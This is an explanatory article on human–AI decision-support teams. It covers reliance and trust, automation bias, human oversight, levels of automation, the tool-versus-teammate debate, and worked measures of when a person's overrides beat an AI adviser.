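# Human–AI Teams in Decision Support: Roles, Trust and Human Oversight

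## AI advisers, trust and reliance

An AI adviser, or AI decision-support system, gives a person a recommendation, a score or an analysis for a decision they have to make. Doctors consult such systems when they read scans, judges when they set bail, and social workers when they choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. The person and the system form a human–AI team when they depend on each other to complete the shared task. The AI's role ranges from a back-up assistant that gives its view only after the person has judged the case to something closer to an equal partner. In all these arrangements, someone has to decide how much weight the AI's output deserves, and research on these teams is largely about how well people do that.

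Suppose a doctor examines a patient with chest pain and diagnoses a strained muscle. An AI adviser with access to the same notes and test results then suggests a blood clot in the lung. The doctor can keep the first diagnosis or switch to the AI's, and the AI can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Doctor accepts the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right: there is a clot** | The patient gets the right treatment (appropriate reliance) | The doctor misses the clot (under-reliance) |
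| **AI is wrong: it is a strained muscle** | The patient gets treatment for a clot that does not exist (over-reliance) | The first, correct diagnosis stands (appropriate reliance) |

Reliance is whether the doctor accepts, adjusts or rejects the advice. It is appropriate when the doctor accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the same terms in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They point out that agreement between a person and an AI is weak evidence of reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer unaided. Without the doctor's written first diagnosis, nobody could tell whether the advice changed anything. Researchers turn counts of the four results into several competing measures.

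Appropriate reliance demands both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and a person can get better at one while getting worse results overall. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who accepts everything gets 90 right and over-relies ten times. A second doctor overrides the AI in 15 cases, rightly in six and mistakenly in nine, and gets 87 right. The second doctor over-relies only four times, but three more patients get the wrong diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis still do not call the first doctor's behaviour appropriate, because they consider someone who accepts every recommendation to be only complying. That seems fair, since compliance gives no protection when the adviser's accuracy drops. But the example shows that a fall in over-reliance is not necessarily an improvement.

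Two tendencies can produce these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) defines it as adopting the recommendation despite having evidence that it is faulty. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Each tendency is distinct from the error it may lead to. For example, the doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis after checking everything and misreading the scan, which is over-reliance without automation bias.

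Human oversight is a person's duty and power to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it. Cohen and colleagues describe a simple case at airport security, where face-recognition software reports whether a traveller matches an identity document and an agent approves or vetoes the result. In many circumstances, software already matches faces better than people do, so the agent's veto needs some justification. One justification is legal. The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, required human oversight of high-risk systems, though critics complained that it did not specify how the overseer would make them safer. Another is that people can improvise. When a flock of geese knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the pilots relied little on the cockpit's decision aids and landed by hand on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The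 ability to improvise is a good reason to keep pilots but a weaker one to keep the airport agent, who faces the same routine comparison hundreds of times and has little to improvise.

### How trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Drawing on social psychology, they describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Reliance also depends on the person's workload, self-confidence and available time. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have the seconds needed to switch it on.

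People may also rely on a system without trusting it, as when a clerk doubts its scores but has no time to check them. Something close to this happened in Poland's job centres. From 2014 they used a scoring system that took 24 items of data about each unemployed person and assigned them to one of three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The government at first intended the system to be advisory, and clerks could override its results. The researcher Jedrzej Niklas, writing for a watchdog group in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, reports early statistics in which they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Yet in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded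 that the system should change. The government decided to scrap it after criticism from auditors and campaigners and a defeat in the Constitutional Court.

The 44% figure from Poland is a share of job centres, not clerks, so it does not prove that the clerks who accepted the scores were the ones who thought them useless. The low override rate does not measure over-reliance either, because nobody has counted how many of the accepted scores were wrong. The case does show that people can go along with a system for reasons that have little to do with believing in it. *How context matters* (2025), an article on oversight in welfare offices that draws on the same Polish system, starts from this point. Earlier research had looked mainly at the overseer's cognitive limits, and the article adds the policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself.

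Experiments have found a similar gap between people's stated trust in AI and their behaviour, though the evidence is thin. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. In the only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, stated trust fell modestly and reliance fell by less. In another, raising the stakes of the decision lowered stated trust more than it changed behaviour. Asking these participants whether they trusted the system would have been a poor way to predict what they did next.

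### From process control to decision support

Concern about people supervising capable machines predates machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers there automated what they could, often because they considered human operators unreliable, and left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators watched the automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

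Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system and taking over when something goes wrong is close to the worst job one could give a person. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may be a novice again at take-over, which tends to come when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Studies of vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors could draw on years of manual experience, which their successors would not have.

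The part of Bainbridge's argument that applies most directly to AI advisers is about checking. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. If the computer uses more factors than a person can, and works faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the output looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why it should be trusted to check the output. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She thought the difficulty remained even if the computer only gave advice, since an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in thinking the problem through. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves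 and checking the computer was extra work. A doctor who fully works up every case and then also reads the AI's recommendation is in a comparable position.

Bainbridge's paper makes an argument supported by scattered studies, and its examples involve physical control, where operators have seconds to act and their manual skills fade. A radiologist with ten minutes and a second scan to compare is better placed to check a system's output. But the difficulty of checking a system that performs better than the person checking it does not depend only on speed.

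In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they found is commonly caused by false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 has the condition that a detector looks for, and the detector catches every such case but also sounds for 5% of the others. About 50 of every 51 alarms are then false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually ignore a real one. The designer could have foreseen this by considering how rare the condition was before setting the alarm's threshold. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on the people who work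 with the automation. It can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad habits may result from a designer's or manager's decision.

Lee and See took up misuse and disuse seven years later and connected both to trust. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. More trust would have helped the mill operators but made the crew's error worse, so Lee and See advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

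Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, and Lee and See described this match in three ways. Calibration is how well trust matches capability overall. A person overtrusts when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrusts when it falls short. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. If an adviser is right about 95% of common fractures and 60% of rare ones, a doctor who expects it to be right about 90% of the time may be well calibrated on average but still trust it far too much on rare fractures, where help would matter most.

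To develop such trust, according to Lee and See, people need to know how the system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. The most accurate system may be the hardest to understand, and they allowed that people could sometimes perform better together with a simpler, less capable one. They also reported evidence that trusting users are not always less careful. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See raised the possibility, for further study, that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust.

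### Advisers that converse

The systems in these papers gave an alarm, a setting or a course. An adviser built on a language model, a system that generates text in reply to text, can suggest that a patient has a blood clot, give reasons, answer the doctor's objection and change its recommendation in response. Fike and colleagues note that much of the older theory developed around structured tasks with fairly stable feedback and a single source of advice, whereas newer advisers produce generative or probabilistic output that people must reconcile with other evidence.

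The things Lee and See wanted people to know are all harder to find out for a general-purpose model. It answers questions on almost anything, so its record in one area is a poor guide to its performance in another, and its designers may have had no narrow purpose in mind. The doctor can ask the model how it works, but the answer is more generated text and may not describe the computation that led to the recommendation. If the explanation rests on the same misreading of the scan as the diagnosis, it will still support the diagnosis. Fike and colleagues found that explanations affect reliance chiefly when people can interpret them and when they fit the way people already think about the problem, but an explanation can fit the doctor's thinking and still be wrong.

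People also tend to respond socially to machines that converse. Lee and See warned in 2004 that a synthetic conversational partner could lead people to attribute human characteristics to a machine and so trust it inappropriately. They also noted that people may comply with a command when they would not act on the same information stated neutrally. Cohen and colleagues report that products such as ChatGPT have increased people's tendency to treat AI socially. They caution against overinterpreting this, because people often say "please" to a machine and withhold criticism of it, yet regard it as an object when asked later. Politeness therefore does not establish misplaced trust, and only a record of people's decisions can show whether a conversational manner makes them accept more wrong advice. The review by Fike and colleagues is of little help on this question because two of its six studies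 dealt with ChatGPT, and neither measured how reliance changed after the model made a mistake.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and decides who gets which advice, so a difference between groups can show that an arrangement or an explanation changed reliance. But experiments are less realistic. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI, and Cohen and colleagues observe that no laboratory can realistically or ethically reproduce the risks of combat. A pooled analysis can show the average effect across many experiments and how much results vary, but it is limited to their participants and tasks, and studies that measure reliance differently are hard to combine. Field studies follow professionals under their real workload, as in the Polish job centres, but often have no comparison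 group or way to learn which decisions were correct. A survey can establish what people believe and say about a system, but because of the gap between trust and reliance, it is a poor guide to what they do with the system's advice. An accident report can reconstruct one failure in great detail, including the order in which people missed the warning signs, but a report on the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* cannot show how many crews relied on the same equipment and arrived safely. Bainbridge also noted that people disclose some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began, so a collection of accident reports is a poor basis for estimating how often overseers fail.

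## The range of arrangements, from back-up assistant to equal partner

The arrangement of a human–AI team specifies who sees the case first, who may start an exchange, who decides, and who is accountable for the result. A hospital that buys software for reading scans has to make all of these choices, and two hospitals with the same software can make them very differently.

### One image, six arrangements

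In breast screening, a radiologist examines a mammogram, or breast X-ray, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A screening service could add an AI to this decision in at least six ways.

| Arrangement | Who sees the image first | Who decides | Who answers for a missed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI on request** | The radiologist, who may or may not consult the AI | The radiologist | The radiologist |
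| **AI as second reader** | The radiologist, who records a reading before the AI gives its own | The radiologist, who can revise the first reading | The radiologist |
| **AI advice first** | The AI, whose advice is on the screen when the radiologist opens the image | The radiologist | The radiologist |
| **AI sorting** | The AI | The AI for images it clears, the radiologist for the rest | The service for cleared images, the radiologist for the rest |
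| **Separate judgements** | Both, neither seeing the other's reading | A third reader or a fixed rule, if the two differ | The third reader, or the service that chose the rule |
| **AI deciding, with review** | The AI | The AI, unless a radiologist overturns its decision | The service, and the reviewer if there was time for a proper review |

The last column gives whoever could reasonably have to explain the error. The law varies between countries and may point to someone else.

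Suppose the image shows a small cancer that the AI misses but the radiologist would find alone. If the AI gives advice only on request, the radiologist probably recalls the woman without consulting it. With AI as second reader, the radiologist marks the cancer, then learns that the AI did not and has to stand by the first reading. If the AI's advice comes first, the radiologist opens an image already labelled normal and may look at it less carefully. If the AI sorts the images, no radiologist sees this one. If the radiologist and the AI judge the image separately, comparing their results reveals the disagreement. If the AI decides, the woman gets an all-clear letter unless a reviewer examines that image closely.

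If instead the radiologist misses the cancer and the AI finds it, AI on request is the worst choice, because a radiologist who sees nothing wrong has little reason to ask. Separate judgements again reveal the disagreement, but the service pays for a full human reading of every image and sometimes for a third reader too. Sorting and automatic decisions save the most reading time and depend most on the AI's accuracy. A Swedish screening trial used a milder form of sorting, in which the AI's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each image.

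AI used on request and AI used as a second reader are both back-up assistants. The arrangement closest to an equal partnership is the one in which the person and the AI make separate judgements. Measuring how much people's behaviour changes from one arrangement to another requires trials that compare them.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers have usually described arrangements by how much the machine does. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Fully autonomous vehicles were beyond the technology of the time. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to get some of the benefits of full autonomy. Their original table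 ran to three pages, and later authors condensed it into ten lines.

| Level | What the computer does | Applied to the mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Offers no help | The radiologist reads the image unaided |
| **2** | Offers a complete set of options | Software lists every possible next step |
| **3** | Narrows the options to a few | Software leaves two: recall now, or repeat the scan early |
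| **4** | Suggests one option | Software suggests a recall |
| **5** | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Software sends the recall letter once the radiologist agrees |
| **6** | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The letter goes out tomorrow unless the radiologist stops it |
| **7** | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and the radiologist gets a notice |
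| **8** | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The radiologist has to look up what happened |
| **9** | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Software reports the cases that it selects |
| **10** | Decides everything and ignores the person | The radiologist has no part |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can pick a different level of automation for each stage. For example, screening software might automatically select and sharpen the images and estimate the probability of cancer, but only suggest a recall and leave the clinic's staff to send the letter.

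The stages distinguish products that the ten levels alone would group together. Software that only circles three suspicious areas does a lot of analysis but makes no choice. Software that prints "recall" without marking anything does the analysis and makes a choice, but gives the radiologist much less to check. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the selection of what to automate mattered because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. A radiologist given the circled image must now decide whether three particular shadows are harmless, and might spend less time on the rest of the breast.

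### What a single ladder merges

The six screening arrangements fit the ten levels poorly. AI on request, AI as second reader and AI advice first all belong at level 4, because in each the computer suggests one option and the radiologist decides, but they differ in who looks first and who starts the exchange. Sorting software acts at level 7 or above on the images it clears and at a much lower level on the rest. Separate judgements have no clear level, because the scale describes a single line of work that passes between a person and a computer.

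Johnson and colleagues give several reasons for this. Sheridan and Verplank titled their table as a description of "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole jobs. The levels also mix work on the task, such as finding options and choosing one, with teamwork, such as asking for approval or reporting back. The order of the levels is doubtful too. Supplying options ranks below choosing between them, but a computer that filters the options may have more influence over the outcome if the person has no other way to learn what they were. Sorting software has this kind of influence in radiology because it determines which images a radiologist will ever see, even though it doesn't suggest conclusions about them.

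"Autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-direction, freedom from outside control. Screening software that reads every image accurately, but only when a radiologist presses a button, is highly self-sufficient but barely self-directed, so a middle rating on a single scale of autonomy would describe neither property accurately.

The ladder also leaves out help that the task does not strictly require. Johnson and colleagues call this soft interdependence, such as telling a colleague that you are running late or reminding them to watch their step. In screening, the software might warn the radiologist that an image is blurred or came from a type of scanner whose images it has rarely processed. Such a warning could easily change the diagnosis, but it does not change the level of automation, because the radiologist could finish the case without it.

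Initiative, authority and interdependence are therefore separate matters, and a design can change one without changing the others. The ten levels do not cover responsibility. At level 6, the radiologist has a day to stop the letter, but the definition does not specify who is to blame if the radiologist was on leave.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects a more basic assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He replaces the ladder with two separate dimensions, automation and human control, so that a design can be high on both. Software might measure every shadow, compare it with the woman's earlier scans and draft the report, while the radiologist sets the software's sensitivity and can overrule any finding. On the ladder, a designer who wanted to protect the radiologist's authority would have to remove some of that help.

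The second dimension is an improvement, but it needs a definition of control. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a report on military AI, cites five conditions from a NATO working group. The person needs freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The clerks in Poland's job centres mostly lacked the time, so they had less control than the rules implied, as would a radiologist who reviews 300 AI decisions in an afternoon.

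### Five kinds of team in experiments

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified whole teams instead of machines. They searched three databases for work published before April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team", and found 53 papers reporting 54 experimental studies. They coded each study with categories that psychologists use for human teams: how far members depend on one another's work, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how communication flows. Five combinations each appeared in at least three studies.

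In the largest group, with 18 studies, the AI is an assistant. One AI advises one person, they take turns, and only the person can make the final decision. In one study, the AI suggested what an image showed, such as a church or a breed of dog, and the person then chose a label. Hughes and Habli note that the person could technically do the whole task alone, and that the AI is there to make the result better or quicker. The doctor deciding between a strained muscle and a blood clot is in this kind of team.

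Ad hoc dependency teams account for 11 studies. These teams have at least three members, who have different jobs, share leadership and communicate freely, usually for one mission. In a simulated reconnaissance flight, for example, an AI navigated while one person flew the aircraft and another took photographs. None of them could simply take over another's job.

Ad hoc forced dependency teams, which appear in six studies, pair one person with one AI. The two interact back and forth, and one of them is in charge. They depend on each other because one member cannot do everything or lacks information that the other has. In a simulated hostage rescue, an AI flew a drone over the area while the person also searched and could take control of the drone.

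In "paired equanimity", one person and one AI do the same job and share the lead. Of the four studies of this arrangement, two used *Rocket League*, a video game in which cars play football, one used a military game in which the pair collected crates, and one used a game about landing on the moon. "Group equanimity", which has three studies, extends the arrangement to three or more members, as when three or four people and an AI each answered a quiz question and then agreed on a team answer.

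Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type of team to another. Lessons from *Rocket League* about how a person and an AI should share the lead would probably not help a radiologist, who leads throughout. Team size doesn't show whether findings will carry over, because an assistant, a forced dependency team and an equal pair can all consist of one person and one AI. A review that averages across these types may produce advice that fits none of them well.

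This argument rests on how the teams differ. Hughes and Habli did not test whether any particular finding fails to transfer, and some findings probably do transfer. Automation bias, for example, could appear in a video game as well as in a clinic. One author did all the coding, using categories that were made for human teams and needed some reinterpretation, but the gap at the equal end of the range does not depend on fine coding decisions. The four studies of equal pairs all used games, where no patient comes to harm and nobody has to explain a bad outcome, so they provide very little evidence on whether an AI should have an equal voice in a diagnosis.

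The classification is also too coarse for some purposes, because studies of the same type can differ in whether people formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In another of the 18 assistant studies, the AI served as second reader. People estimated the price of a house, then saw the AI's figure and adjusted their estimate. In the image study, the AI's advice came first. Hughes and Habli put both studies in the same group because the person and the AI take turns in each.

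### What papers mean by "team"

In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a reviewer relies on the team label. They chose 86 of 419 records on human–AI teams and AI-supported collaboration to read in full. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 seemed to be core evidence about people working with AI. After the full reading, 36 of those 74 no longer counted as core evidence. Of these, 16 could only help to explain a mechanism, 12 were theory or background, and 8 did not describe the human side well enough to classify. Four other papers were added to the core group.

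A paper's use of team language was a poor guide to who was in the team. Terms such as teamwork or coordination were used to describe results in 14 of the 27 papers that studied one person with one AI, and in 20 of the 23 that studied several people working together as peers. Shi and colleagues contrast a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, with one of simulated intensive-care teams. Each endoscopist watched videos with and without AI support, which provides evidence about how a doctor uses advice. In the intensive-care study, physicians and nurses worked in groups of four with an AI, so it could show whether people spoke up and knew whom to ask. A review that pooled the two studies as "AI in clinical teams" would be using the endoscopist study as evidence about conversations between colleagues, although it included none.

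Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Without that information, one cannot interpret results from arrangements with more than one person. If two radiologists read the same mammogram and both see the AI's score first, the score may lead them to the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If only one sees the score, the other still provides an independent check.

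Shi and colleagues chose their 86 papers to cover a wide range of settings, so the counts do not show how common each problem is in the field. People also found the papers difficult to classify. Before discussion, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in 9 of 16 papers and another pair in 7 of 15. Language models were not a reliable substitute for reading the full papers. Two models working only from titles, abstracts and similar details were unanimous across four runs on how to screen 53 papers, but 17 of those answers differed from the full-text result.

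### Tool or teammate

Some researchers think "team" is the right aim for AI even where it poorly describes current systems. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from how people work together. People who do so enter what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue a shared goal, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They must also be able to predict and redirect one another and maintain shared knowledge.

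Klein and colleagues used these requirements to derive ten challenges for machines. A machine teammate should, for example, accept the joint goals and detect when its partner is in trouble. It should also make its own state and intentions obvious, negotiate over goals when circumstances change, and draw attention to what matters without overwhelming people with messages. In one of their examples, an aircraft has ice on its wings, and the automation compensates for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it is close to its limit. The crew then takes over late, when the aircraft is already hard to handle.

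Their standard was so high that they thought no automation then available or on the horizon could fully enter a Basic Compact of the kind people have. They imagined that machines might one day be teammates in the way a young child or a novice is. They also saw a conflict within their list, because a machine that adapts more to its user may become harder to predict. Fifteen years later, Johnson and Vera (2019) still considered the lack of "teaming intelligence", the knowledge and skill to manage interdependence, one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems.

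The National Academies committee agreed that AI systems fell well short of being good teammates, but defended the term "teammate". An AI system can act with some independence and adjust to what a soldier does. A helmet or a map can do neither, so it isn't part of the team even though the soldier depends on it. The committee argued that the need for coordination grows as AI systems become more capable. Thinking of the AI as a teammate directs designers towards mutual support and back-up. The committee also saw no need for every team member to be human, since armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals without expecting a search dog to search as a person would.

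Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because of its effect on users and designers. He asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate it implies, or whether users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person who remains in control. The National Academies committee cites Groom and Nass (2007) as making similar points, along with a 2005 paper by Klein, Feltovich and Woods, three of the five people who had set out the ten challenges a year earlier. Evidently, someone can believe that machines need the skills of a team player and still be wary of calling them teammates.

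The committee and Shneiderman disagree less than their argument over the word "teammate" suggests. The committee wanted a human in charge, for ethical and practical reasons, and rejected the idea that calling a person and an AI a team makes them equal in authority or responsibility. Shneiderman does not deny that software can be helpful in the ways the committee wanted. They disagree about whether users will understand "teammate" as the committee meant it, which is a question about people's behaviour that neither side's argument settles.

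"Tool" seems the better word for an AI that advises one person who decides. Hughes and Habli found it hard to explain what makes the AI in their largest group more than a tool. They calculate that a strict definition, requiring unique capabilities and a real teammate, would exclude 25 of their 54 studies, including all the equal pairs and groups. But Klein and colleagues' requirements remain useful whatever the system is called. Screening software that performs badly on images from a new scanner should warn the radiologist, just as the aircraft's automation should have warned the crew.

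### What "equal" could mean

An AI could equal a person in the weight its judgement carries, the job it does, or its freedom to start an exchange or propose a change of plan. Current software could be equal in any of these ways on a narrow task. It cannot share responsibility as a colleague does, because it cannot lose a licence, pay compensation or justify itself to a patient's family in a way that would satisfy them. Keeping a record of its recommendations does not make up for this because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a record creates accountability only if someone can question the decision, correct it or impose a penalty.

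Equal weight is therefore possible without equal responsibility, but it can be unfair to the person. For example, a radiologist and an AI might judge a mammogram separately, under a rule that the service follows whichever reading has the higher stated confidence. The radiologist wants to recall the woman, but the AI does not and is more confident, so she is not recalled. She turns out to have cancer. The radiologist was right but had no power to act on it. If the service still holds the radiologist responsible for the case, the radiologist takes all of the blame despite having only an equal say in the decision. The people who chose the rule deserve the blame more.

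Recalling the woman if either the radiologist or the AI finds her image suspicious would avoid this. The two would still have equal weight, and the radiologist could always act on a suspicious image. But more healthy women would come back for tests, because every false alarm from either reader would lead to a recall. The AI cannot decide for the service whether that trade-off is worthwhile, so someone at the service has to choose the rule and answer for it.

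## What theory predicts and how reliance is measured

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether each of 100 patients with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung. The doctor writes down a first answer, sees the AI adviser's answer and then gives a final one. Later tests show which answers were right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right at first** | 55 | 10 |
| **Doctor wrong at first** | 30 | 5 |

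The doctor alone would score 65 and the AI 85. They disagree in 40 cases, and because the answer can only be yes or no, one of them must be right. The AI is right in 30 of these cases, and the doctor switches to its answer in 21 and stays wrong in nine. The doctor is right in the other ten, but keeps the correct answer in only six and switches to the wrong one in four. The doctor changes nothing when the two agree, and they agree on the correct answer in 55 cases, so the final score is 55 + 21 + 6 = 82.

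The AI has helped the doctor, who gets 82 cases right with it and 65 without it. This is augmentation, which means that the person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with the AI also does better than the AI alone. The doctor with the AI gets three fewer cases right than the AI alone, so a hospital that cared only about the number of right answers would do better to use the AI alone.

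### Two measures of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios that can describe the doctor's decisions. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Here it is 21/30, or 70%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here it is 6/10, or 60%. Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 100% on both.

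Researchers need both ratios because the same change can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed only the important features. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

Both ratios leave out the 60 cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start, because that agreement is no evidence of reliance. An older method includes them and counts every wrong AI answer that matches the final decision as over-reliance, even the five errors that the doctor had made independently. By that method, the doctor over-relies on nine of the AI's 15 wrong answers (60%), whereas Schemmer and colleagues' method gives four out of ten (40%). Of the 22 experiments with objective measures that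 Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older method and ten used the newer one, so two papers can report quite different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved identically.

Agreement with the AI is easier to count but much less informative. The doctor's final answers match the AI's in 85 cases, of which 60 matched before the doctor saw any advice. Two other doctors could start with the same answers and also switch 25 times. One switches only when the AI is right and scores 90. The other switches in ten cases where the AI is wrong and 15 where it is right, and scores 70. All three doctors agree with the AI 85 times and switch 25 times, so neither count distinguishes the best from the worst. Eight of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported agreement and eight reported switching.

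Trust questionnaires have a different problem. They can miss differences in reliance, as one did in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. Two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first unaided and then with an AI's advice. For half of them, the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without. Relative AI reliance was 39% with highlighting and 30% without, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Relative self-reliance hardly differed.

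Asking people directly about their reliance works a little better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if the correlation were perfect, we would learn only how often people follow advice, which is the same for the doctor who scores 70 and the one who scores 90.

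The two ratios often rest on very few cases. Each participant in the hotel experiment judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight of them. Since people got slightly more than half of the reviews right unaided, a typical person's relative self-reliance depended on about four decisions. The researchers also selected the reviews so that the AI would be wrong half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%. People who get wrong advice that often may become more suspicious of it than they would at work.

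The ratios also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they do when AI is the second reader. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had this step. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions do not, and that people may stick to their first answer. High relative self-reliance in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about a doctor who opens a file with the AI's answer already on the screen, and weaker still because nearly all the experiments studied novices.

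### The break-even rule

Whether a person's overrides are good enough to justify them depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its right answers that the person accepts, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The accuracy of the pair is then

*a* · *h* + (1 − *a*) · *c*

The pair beats the AI if this is greater than *a*, and rearranging gives

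*c* > (1 − *h*) · *a* / (1 − *a*)

In the 100-case example, the doctor ends up accepting 76 of the AI's 85 right answers, so *h* is about 0.89. The doctor corrects six of the AI's 15 wrong answers, so *c* is 0.40. This is lower than the relative self-reliance of 0.60 because the denominator of *c* includes the five errors that the doctor shared. Under the rule, *c* must exceed 9/85 × 85/15, or 0.60, so the doctor corrects too few errors to make up for rejecting nine right answers.

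The equations in Schoeffer and colleagues' paper lead to the same condition in terms of counts, that correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones. The doctor overrode the AI 15 times and was right six times. If the doctor had kept their own answer in all ten cases where only they were right, the score would have been 86, one more than the AI's. A higher score would also have required the doctor to reject fewer of the AI's right answers, because the doctor had no reason to question the five errors they both made.

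This doctor has some ability to tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues show that someone with no such ability can never be expected to beat an AI that performs better than chance. If the doctor had overridden 15 answers picked at random, the expected score would have been 74.5. The doctor's judgement added seven or eight correct answers to that score, but it had to add more than ten to beat the AI.

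This standard rises steeply as the AI improves. The rule can also be written as *c* / (1 − *h*) > *a* / (1 − *a*), where the left side is how many times more likely the person is to override a wrong answer than a right one.

| AI accuracy | How many times likelier the person must be to override a wrong answer than a right one | Share of right answers the person can afford to reject while correcting 40% of wrong ones |
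|---|---|---|
| **70%** | more than 2.3 | less than 17% |
| **85%** | more than 5.7 | less than 7% |
| **90%** | more than 9 | less than 4.4% |
| **95%** | more than 19 | less than 2.1% |

The doctor in the example is 3.8 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That would be enough to improve on an AI that is right 70% of the time, but not on one that is right 85% of the time. If the hospital installs an AI with 95% accuracy and the doctor still rejects 11% of its right answers, then out of every 100 cases the doctor rejects about ten right answers, while the AI makes only five errors. By the rule, *c* would have to be 2.0, which is impossible because nobody can correct more than 100% of the errors. A doctor who still corrected 40% of the errors, or two out of five, could reject only one of the 95 right answers and still improve on the AI.

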